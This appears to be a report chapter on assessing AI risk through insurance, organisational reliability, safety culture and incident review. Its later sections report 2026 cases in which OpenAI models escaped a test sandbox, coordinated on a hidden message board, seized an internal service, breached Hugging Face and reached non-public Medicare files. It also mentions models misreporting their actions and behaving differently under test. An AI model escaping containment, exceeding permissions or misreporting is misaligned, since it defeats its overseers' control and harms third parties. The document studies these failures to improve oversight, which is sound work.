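Insurers are another possible check, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer charges now for harm that may come later, which helps counter present bias and the weaker incentive that people with short careers have to consider later harm. It also bases the premium on its own estimate of the risk, which helps if the founder is too optimistic. Trout asks when insurance makes companies more careful overall. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although he says it did not fund the research.

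The two-firm race shows how much the details matter. Suppose both firms must insure against the loss of 300, and the insurer knows the true chance of disaster. The premium is 3 if both firms are careful, 30 if one is fast and 57 if both are fast. The table shows how much better speed looks under this insurance to a firm that still estimates the risk at half its true level.

| Insurance | Apparent advantage of speed |
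|---|---|
| None | 12.75 |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the true risk | −0.75 |
| Full cover, with the same premium for careful and fast firms | 26.25 |
| Cover for 60 of the 300, with a premium that reflects the true risk | 10.05 |

An accurate premium makes taking care a slightly better option for the firm, even though the firm is as optimistic as before. If the insurer can't tell a careful firm from a fast one and charges both the same, insurance makes matters worse, because even a firm with correct beliefs would go fast once doing so no longer cost it anything extra. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

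Insurers reduce moral hazard by inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover careless ones. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. They were already better drivers than average, so the result may not apply to companies that would rather avoid inspection. Trout expects optimistic companies to buy too little insurance, so he favours making it compulsory.

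Trout proposes that a specialised insurer cover a few large developers for catastrophes only. No developer could meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by its customers, which would give the developers a direct interest in one another's safety. The law would also have to make clear that developers must pay for the harm, preferably whether or not they were at fault. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent accidents, and Trout mentions cases in which insurers hired lawyers who helped companies bury damaging information.

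The American nuclear industry has a similar system. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer now requires membership of that body and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but the industry also has a government regulator that can revoke licences. The plant at Three Mile Island had liability insurance before the accident, so insurance alone did not prevent it.

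The last row of the table illustrates losses that are too large to insure fully. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, a fifth of the $100 billion that counted as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. If insurance covers only a fifth of the loss, speed still looks better to the optimistic firm. Nobody can insure against human extinction. Trout replies that precautions against moderately large disasters should also reduce the risk of the largest ones, to the extent that the two are related. This is plausible for precautions such as protecting a model from thieves, but less so where the danger appears only in more capable systems. He has also suggested that the government could insure the largest losses and charge developers according to their risk.

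The insurer also has to estimate the risk better than the developer does. If it made the same mistake of halving every probability, its premiums would be half as high and the firms would race exactly as they do without insurance. Trout concedes that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has thought of, and there have been no AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. Insurers do tend to charge more when they are uncertain, so they may at least err on the side of caution.

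Several companies already sell insurance for small and medium-sized AI failures, but Trout thinks it is too early to tell whether their customers have become more careful. If cover for catastrophes becomes available, risk assessors could also use its price as evidence of risk. For example, if a developer reports the same risk for two successive models but its insurer doubles the premium for the second without changing the terms or the amount of cover, a reviewer should ask what the insurer noticed that the developer's assessment left out.

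## How to assess the organisation that makes the AI system

A developer can measure a danger correctly and still release the model if the result doesn't reach someone who can and will stop the release. Suppose the software company's tests would detect 90% of models that could seriously help criminals attack a hospital. If the engineer who sees the result reports it 70% of the time, the manager passes on 80% of reports, and the executive in charge stops the release in 60% of those cases, the company stops only 30% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6). A perfect test would raise this to 34%, while an executive who acted on every warning would raise it to 50%. An assessment that covers only the model leaves out the three steps that follow the test.

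Accidents seem to cause more of the recorded harm than malice does. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) found malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. The database depends on what people choose to report, and criminals have had much better models since 2021, so the share may be higher now.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

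The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not follow. A maintenance tag covered a light that would have shown them that a valve was closed.

In Perrow's theory, two properties make a system dangerous in this way. One is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to think. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads before someone notices.

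AI training can go wrong in a similar way. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code reversed the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated lowest. Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty that affected how natural the text was, and the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that the people rating the text should have had a way to stop the process, as workers on a Toyota assembly line do.

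Researchers in California studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's conclusion, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and electricity grids. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised this work as five attributes of high-reliability organisations. The right-hand column below applies each attribute to an AI developer.

| Attribute | What these organisations do | Possible sign at an AI developer |
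|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every failure and near miss, and worry that they are not looking hard enough if they find none | Staff investigate odd behaviour in a test even though it did no harm |
| Reluctance to simplify | Ask people with different training to interpret the same event | Someone outside the training team looks for other explanations of a good test result |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group who always know what the system is doing | Named staff watch long training runs, including at night |
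| Commitment to resilience | Practise responding to surprises | The company rehearses withdrawing a model that hospitals already use |
| Under-specification of structures | Let whoever has the expertise decide, and let anyone halt operations | A junior tester can stop a training run without asking permission |

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies these attributes to the AI system and its users as a single team. He proposes, for example, that the system combine several different models, so that an error in one matters less. He also suggests that it watch its human colleagues for complacency or overconfidence and be able to halt their work. This second idea looks less attractive now that developers have found models misreporting their own actions.

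Dietterich's more useful advice is to avoid deploying AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but had 2,451 false alarms, or 91% of all alarms. Staff in a control room could check each alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not, so Dietterich doubts that any organisation could safely use the same tool in police body cameras. In the hospital example, the developer should likewise ask whether a small hospital could check the model's code, or only a large one.

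The evidence for the five attributes is limited because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. They did not compare these organisations with similar ones that had suffered disasters, which might have had the same attributes.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory disagree about whether good management can overcome a dangerous design. Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, argued that a complex system needs local decisions, because only the people on the spot understand what is happening, but a tightly coupled one needs central control, because there is no time for debate. He thought no organisation could have both. As Williams and Yampolskiy explain, high-reliability researchers reply that training and a shared culture can lead people to make the same decision independently. These researchers also see backup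 systems as protection, while Perrow saw them as more parts that could interact.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls in what had looked like a favourable case for high reliability, since the armed forces had strict discipline and a great deal of money, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer drove out to stop them.

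Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Here a warning system had created the danger. Sagan also found that units often hid or explained away their mistakes, which made it harder to learn from them. Todd La Porte, one of the high-reliability researchers, objected that his group had never claimed to know how to prevent every accident. The close calls can also support high-reliability theory, because someone on the spot usually intervened in time. They show that adding safeguards can create new risks, but they don't show that disaster was likely within any particular period.

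Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Samir Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile normal accident theory and high reliability theory by taking time into account. A system with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year will almost certainly have one eventually, but the chance over 30 years is only about 3%. High-reliability practices may keep the yearly chance low at first. Then staff gradually stop following procedure because their shortcuts seem to work, until an emergency requires close coordination that they can no longer manage. An assessor should therefore not assume that a developer that was careful two years ago is still careful now.

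### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has happened yet. Her 1996 book examines the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after take-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

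The space shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When an early flight came back with a damaged O-ring, engineers investigated, calculated that the seal could survive worse, and accepted the risk. Later flights came back with more damage, and each time the engineers raised the amount they considered acceptable. The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting because the forecast was far colder than for any previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

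The discussion that evening concentrated on the flights with damage, which made the evidence look weaker than it was. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also counted the flights without damage. It found damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300.

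Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed the rules and did not think they were gambling with lives. An assessor who looked only for broken rules would have missed the problem. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, explained what was wrong with the engineers' reasoning (quoted in Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024, *Affirmative safety*). The designers had not expected the damage, so it was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint. The fact that the damage had not yet led to catastrophe was "no guarantee that it will not the next time".

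An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its standard forbids models from contacting outside computers during a test. One model does so without causing harm, and staff record this as a known quirk. The next model contacts several, and staff compare it with the previous model instead of the standard. An assessor can look for this by asking for every exception the company has granted, then checking whether staff fixed the cause of each or just relaxed the standard.

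### Safety as a problem of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as intended. In her STAMP model, a system is a hierarchy that includes managers and regulators as well as machines. Each level controls the one below and needs information back from it. Control fails if an instruction is missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon, or if the information does not return. For instance, a release committee with the power to block the software company's model might receive the test results a day after the launch, even though the testers and the committee both followed their instructions.

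Leveson accepts Perrow's warning that extra safeguards can add complexity, but thinks they help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Removing the hazard is better still. A company that tests its AI model on computers with no connection to the outside world needs fewer alarms and has a simpler system.

Leveson designed STAMP partly because she doubts that anyone can know the probabilities in a conventional risk model. STAMP can show where control might fail but not how often, so a company cannot use it to check whether a risk is below a 1% limit. A company with such a limit still needs an estimate, and could use STAMP to find steps that the estimate leaves out.

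### Six causes of past disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this literature to AI. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model classifies things.) The paper identifies six organisational causes of past disasters and describes how each might appear at a company that develops AI.

| Cause | Example | Possible sign at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger | Staff treat a good score on a standard test as proof of safety |
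| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Safety reviewers cannot block a release |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | New models follow so quickly that staff have no time to fix the last one |
| No bad news | Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank | Research on harms has to go through the legal and publicity departments |
| Safe parts in an unsafe system | Chernobyl | The company adds filters without studying how they work together |
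| Passing on responsibility | Fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car | Users must catch the model's mistakes |

The bank's case is the most relevant to risk assessment. An internal test showed that a rise in interest rates could badly damage its bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money. If an AI company's first result came out above its limit, the company could do the same by revising its estimate of how many criminals would use the model. A reviewer should ask which assumptions changed after the first result.

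An organisation can face dangerous pressure even without a commercial rival, as Chernobyl shows. Kroll and colleagues report that a planned safety test there ran late into the night because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their quarterly quotas. The operators on the late shift did not recognise the danger this had created.

The six causes are a good source of questions but do not show how likely a disaster is. Kroll and colleagues start from known disasters, so they cannot say how many organisations rush work or suppress bad news without having a disaster. They also use Chernobyl to illustrate three of the six causes, which suggests that the categories overlap.

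Kroll and colleagues warn companies against treating culture as a tool, which they summarise as "Culture is not an operating system". A company cannot create a safety culture by adding a training course or appointing an official critic. In experiments, people who only play devil's advocate have little effect on a group. Even sincere critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. The Challenger engineers, for example, objected to the launch but could not stop it.

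Kroll and colleagues say it helps to decide in advance that certain concerns will be decisive. They point to the "error budget" that some technology companies use to keep their websites running. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but the company discourages this and requires a written review afterwards. The method works partly because customers notice when a website goes down, so the company has its own reasons to keep the promise. Kroll and colleagues think that regulation or other outside pressure has to enforce safety where it conflicts with a company's interests.

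### Whether the risk comes "from AI"

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI", particularly from systems that do not yet exist. They argue that harm arises when a model interacts with people, companies and other technology in a particular setting. In their view, people who warn of an AI apocalypse ignore what other industries have learned and distract from those whom AI already harms, such as Black patients whose medical needs a widely used algorithm underestimated. They add that surprising behaviour is common in complex software and is not evidence of a fundamentally new kind of capability.

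The case for keeping the phrase is that some hazards depend heavily on what the model does. An advanced model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which a reactor cannot do. Engineers also understand reactors much better than large AI models. Waiting for real examples would be a poor policy if the first serious one might be irreversible, and high-reliability organisations look for failures that have never happened.

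Kroll and colleagues are right that testing a model alone cannot establish that it is safe in use, but that is no reason for assessors to ignore dangers that come from the model's own behaviour. When OpenAI's models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, both the models' actions and the company's failure to contain them mattered. Leveson's method could cover both by treating the model as a part of the system that may not follow instructions. The remaining disagreement is largely about how to divide attention between present harms and possible future ones, which is partly a question of values.

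### How other industries measure safety culture

Psychologists usually measure safety climate, the staff's shared impression of how much safety matters at work. A questionnaire at an AI company might ask whether employees agree that "my manager would delay a launch if I raised a serious concern". Answers from whole teams are the most informative, since one unhappy employee may give a low score for personal reasons.

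Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that workplaces with a better safety climate have fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation for whole groups of workers is typically about −0.2 to −0.4, so climate accounts for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation. Accidents also affect the climate. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a workplace's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries, perhaps because people who have seen a colleague get hurt trust their employer less. These studies mostly concern injuries such as falls, so they are weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

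The nuclear industry combines questionnaires with other evidence. Wasil and colleagues describe how international teams of experts visit plants for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The teams watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organisation's past decisions. They assess matters such as how managers communicate about safety and whether safety gets enough money. Wasil and colleagues propose that AI developers should have to provide evidence of their safety culture or score high enough in an independent assessment.

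An AI company would be harder to assess in this way than a nuclear plant. Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with many similar ones and with procedures that the industry has refined for decades, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and they disagree about which procedures they need. An inspector could still check whether safety reviewers had enough time before each launch and whether managers followed the reviewers' advice.

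### Why a low incident count can be a bad sign

Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units found more recorded errors in units whose staff rated their leaders and teamwork more highly. She had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. The recorded error rates differed about tenfold between the highest and lowest units. A researcher who did not know these results then visited the units and found that staff in those with more recorded errors talked more openly about mistakes, so they had probably reported more errors rather than made more. The study could not prove this, because it covered only eight units and had no way to count errors that nobody recorded.

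Edmondson's later work popularised the term psychological safety, which means a shared belief that people can admit mistakes or raise concerns without punishment or embarrassment. Kroll and colleagues consider it central to safety but note that researchers have more often measured its effect on productivity.

Incident counts can mislead because teams report different shares of their safety problems. Suppose one AI team has 40 problems in a year and reports 10% of them, while another has 20 and reports 80%. The first team's record lists four problems and the second's lists 16, although the second team is safer. To estimate the reporting rate, an assessor could compare staff reports with an independent source. If computer logs show that a model exceeded its permissions 50 times and staff reported ten of these, the reporting rate for that kind of problem is 20%.

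A company can misjudge its safety by measuring the wrong thing. An explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had treated a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe, but avoiding slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion. An AI developer might likewise receive few complaints about offensive answers while making no progress in stopping its models from escaping a test environment.

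### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice gives examples of the healthy risk culture that its signatories promise to promote. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions leaders who set the tone, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that staff should be able to challenge decisions and should regularly receive information about the company's whistleblower protection policy.

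One of the Code's examples of a healthy culture is an anonymous survey finding that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about severe risks, know how to do so and understand the company's framework. This is only an example, so a company can sign the Code without running a survey, and a company that runs one doesn't have to use an outside body or publish the results. There is no well-known independent survey of a frontier developer's whole staff that outsiders could use to compare companies.

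### What former employees can show

Outsiders learn about these companies' cultures mainly from people who have left. On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had worked at the company for three and a half years. He had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

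Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He was criticising iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wants developers to plan slowly and have several layers of protection, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. High-reliability researchers recommend something similar. The organisations they studied make only limited use of trial and error, because a single error may be fatal.

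The newsletter thezvi quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, who agreed with Robinson and regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He accepted that some lessons require experience, but objected to companies releasing models with flaws they already know about, which speeds up releases but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told him not to regret it and called iterative deployment "a massive success", arguing that if further progress is now too dangerous, the company will have learned this by releasing models. Assessors can check whether a flaw that later caused harm was in the company's records before the launch. If it was, the company cannot say that it had to release the model to discover the flaw, and repeatedly accepting such flaws would be normalisation of deviance.

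OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second claim. But a company that stops after discovering a problem may still be relying on trial and error, so the reply does not answer Robinson's main criticism.

Robinson was in a good position to see how the company prepared for launches, but one critical essay is weak evidence about a whole company. Even a healthy organisation with thousands of employees will have some who leave unhappy. Suppose the chance of such an essay appearing is 90% if a company has a bad culture and 60% if it has a good one. A reader who had thought the two cultures equally likely should, after seeing the essay, put the chance of a bad culture at 60%. A lack of public criticism can also mislead. Until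 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

Other former employees have made similar complaints. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports the resignation of Jan Leike, who led research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Another former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on AI's dangers, though he could not speak for everyone who had left. One person's grievance cannot explain complaints that have continued for more than two years. But these critics worked in related jobs and could read one another's statements, so their accounts are not independent. Gizmodo also lists several safety leaders who have left OpenAI since 2024,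 but departures without a stated reason are even weaker evidence, because people also change jobs for money, rest or a new project.

Accounts from outside the safety teams are a useful check. Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny* summarises a post by Calvin French-Owen, who saw the workforce grow from about 1,000 to 3,000 in a year. His team built a product in seven weeks, often working past 11 at night. This supports Robinson's description of a company in a hurry. But French-Owen also wrote that more people at OpenAI worked on safety than outsiders might expect, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm. There is therefore better evidence that OpenAI moves very fast than that its speed has made it careless.

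Some of Robinson's claims would be easy to check. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could say how many such people it employs. It could also publish how often safety reviewers have asked it to delay a launch, and how often it has done so.

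## Learning from incidents, near misses and quiet periods

Once a model is in use, its developer can compare the risk assessment with what happens. Serious accidents are rare, so most reviews cover a period in which little went wrong. People tend to be too reassured by such a record and too alarmed after an accident.

### What a clean record can show

In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues tested whether people treat a rare risk differently when they discover it for themselves. In one of their problems, students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some students read these figures. Others had to learn about the options by pressing buttons on a screen. Each press showed one possible result, and they could stop whenever they liked. Of the students who read the figures, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

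People who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, as prospect theory predicts, while people who learn about it from their own experience tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Small samples explain much of the gap. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times per option, and an event with a 10% chance on each press has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven presses. Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined more than 70,000 choices in 2018 and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. Some of the gap remained even when sampling error had almost disappeared.

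A developer's record is also a small sample. If every release carries a 1% chance of disaster, a team has a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing none in 50 releases, and it might then conclude that its checks work. Fifty clean releases do rule out large risks, since a team facing a 10% chance each time would get through them all only 0.5% of the time. But at the usual 95% confidence level, they are compatible with any risk up to about 6% per release. This limit also assumes that every release is equally dangerous, and the next model may be far more capable than the last.

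The gap between how people judge risks from descriptions and from experience might help explain why outsiders who read about a 1% risk are more alarmed than staff who have released many models safely, though Hertwig's participants were students, not AI developers.

A quiet period may also contain incidents that nobody noticed. If a company's monitoring catches one in five serious breaches, and three occur in a year, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that it catches none of them.

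### When luck passes for good management

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could correct the false comfort of quiet periods. But Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that people often treat near misses as successes. Their participants, who included business students, NASA staff and contractors, read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Short of time, he had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a peer review.

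The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, which had three endings. In one, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft kept working because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the flaw caused the same problem and the mission failed because of the sun's position. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the failure.

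A calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose spacecraft develop a fault in 2% of missions under a careful manager and 20% under a careless one, and half of the missions with a fault succeed by luck. Before a mission, we think its manager is equally likely to be careful or careless.

| Outcome | If careful | If careless | Chance that the manager is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 98% | 80% | 45% |
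| Fault, saved by luck | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| Fault, spacecraft lost | 1% | 10% | 91% |

The near miss is as much evidence against the manager as the loss, because only luck separates them.

Near misses can also make people bolder. In another of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that it had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone saw the same probability of wheel failure. They seemed to feel safer without revising that probability. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when a near miss was described as a disaster that almost happened than when it was described as one that did not happen.

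These participants judged invented stories with nothing at stake, but real organisations have made similar mistakes. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they ignored or discounted incidents.

### How harm distorts a review

After a disaster, reviewers are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that a known outcome was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Judging from the passage, those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who had been told that the British won gave it about 57%.

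Hindsight bias can make a reasonable decision look negligent. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision on flood precautions. Three quarters of those judging in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify further precautions. Most of those who knew that a flood had followed thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result even when the odds at the time are known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 with a story about a heart operation that had an 8% chance of killing the patient. Students rated the decision to operate more highly when the patient survived than when the patient died, although both versions of the story gave the same odds.

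People who expect this treatment have a reason not to report mistakes, which is one way a unit can end up with the low error counts that misled readers in Edmondson's study. Denmark tried to remove that reason in 2001 by letting air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without penalty. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the protection.

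### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated during a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report accompanying it.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
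| Late May | An internal team saw a model using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to models using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that models had taken control of an internal software service | They shut the service down and fixed the faults they had found; tests resumed on 7 July |
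| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the attack on Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took at least a week to find out. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

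Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them. Much of the problem was communication. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the response still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on these tests.

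OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the comparison after studying the incident, and it had tuned the monitors it used in its review to find this type of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitoring's designers had never seen.

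*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of how the models behaved. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say they have disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process, so the account of who knew what relies mainly on OpenAI's statements.

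### The delay over Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 another OpenAI model gained access to non-public files behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the model was looking up medicine spending for an internal test. The site held no personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

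| Delay | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency noticing it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

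June had looked quiet until OpenAI searched billions of past runs for misconduct and discovered the access. It told ITPro that it spent the following weeks "validating and investigating the facts". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company then wrote to an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and that staff checked this inbox once a day. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accepted that the company's protocols were not good enough.

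The government made mistakes too. On 15 September, Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, rated the incident's impact as "low". But KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the model had done until a briefing a week later. Fear of criticism can evidently speed up reporting as well as suppress it. Officials were thinking about how the delay would look, and on 19 September a member of a minister's staff suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

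### Drift, error and hindsight

The decision of 27 June partly fits normalisation of deviance, because responders knew that models were communicating in a way the test was not meant to allow and let the test continue. But this was a single judgement by on-call staff, so we would need to know whether earlier departures had made this one seem ordinary.

NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* describes a better candidate. OpenAI's models had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. NASA's engineers made the same kind of comparison about the shuttle's damaged seals. Still, OpenAI was explaining why it had not disclosed the episode, and its staff may have been working hard on the cause.

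Ordinary error explains other facts better. The leaders who handled the July alert had never heard of the message board, so they cannot have grown used to it. Leaving the monitors off these tests and sending news of a government breach to a general inbox both look like gaps in procedure.

It is harder to say whether the staff on duty on 27 June made a bad decision. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report that they "could have". "Should have" implies that a reasonable person would have acted, while "could have" implies only that the information was there. To know which is right, we would need to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing. Even if 99 in 100 had, continuing might have been unwise. For example, if a pause costs $20,000 and would prevent a breach costing $10 million, it is worthwhile whenever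 the chance of a breach is above 0.2%.

We also cannot conclude that stopping the test in June would have prevented the attack. OpenAI fixed the faults it found in early July, but models regained access to the internet one day after the tests resumed. An earlier pause would have helped only if staff had used it to ask both how and why the models kept getting around their limits.

### How to run the review

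A company can limit hindsight bias by recording its estimates before anything happens. For each release, assessors should write down the probability of several specific events in the coming year, with their reasons. Some should be minor events, such as a model exceeding its permissions, because disasters are too rare to test calibration. If a team gives 100 unrelated events a 2% chance each and eight of them happen, the estimates were almost certainly too low, since eight or more would happen only about once in a thousand times if the estimates were accurate. On-call staff should also note why they let a test continue after an alert. If they had done so on 27 June, the note would have answered questions that nobody can now settle from the outcome.

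Reviewers should then score near misses by what could have happened. ARMS, a group of airline safety specialists, published a method in 2010 that rates an event by the most credible outcome if it had turned into an accident and by how effective the remaining barriers were. In the Medicare case, Information Age reports that the model had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another agency. If that agency's defences had been as weak as the portal's, the harm could have been much worse, so a "low" rating captures only the actual damage. Reviewers can imagine a catastrophe after almost any event, so they should change one circumstance at a time and explain why the change is realistic.

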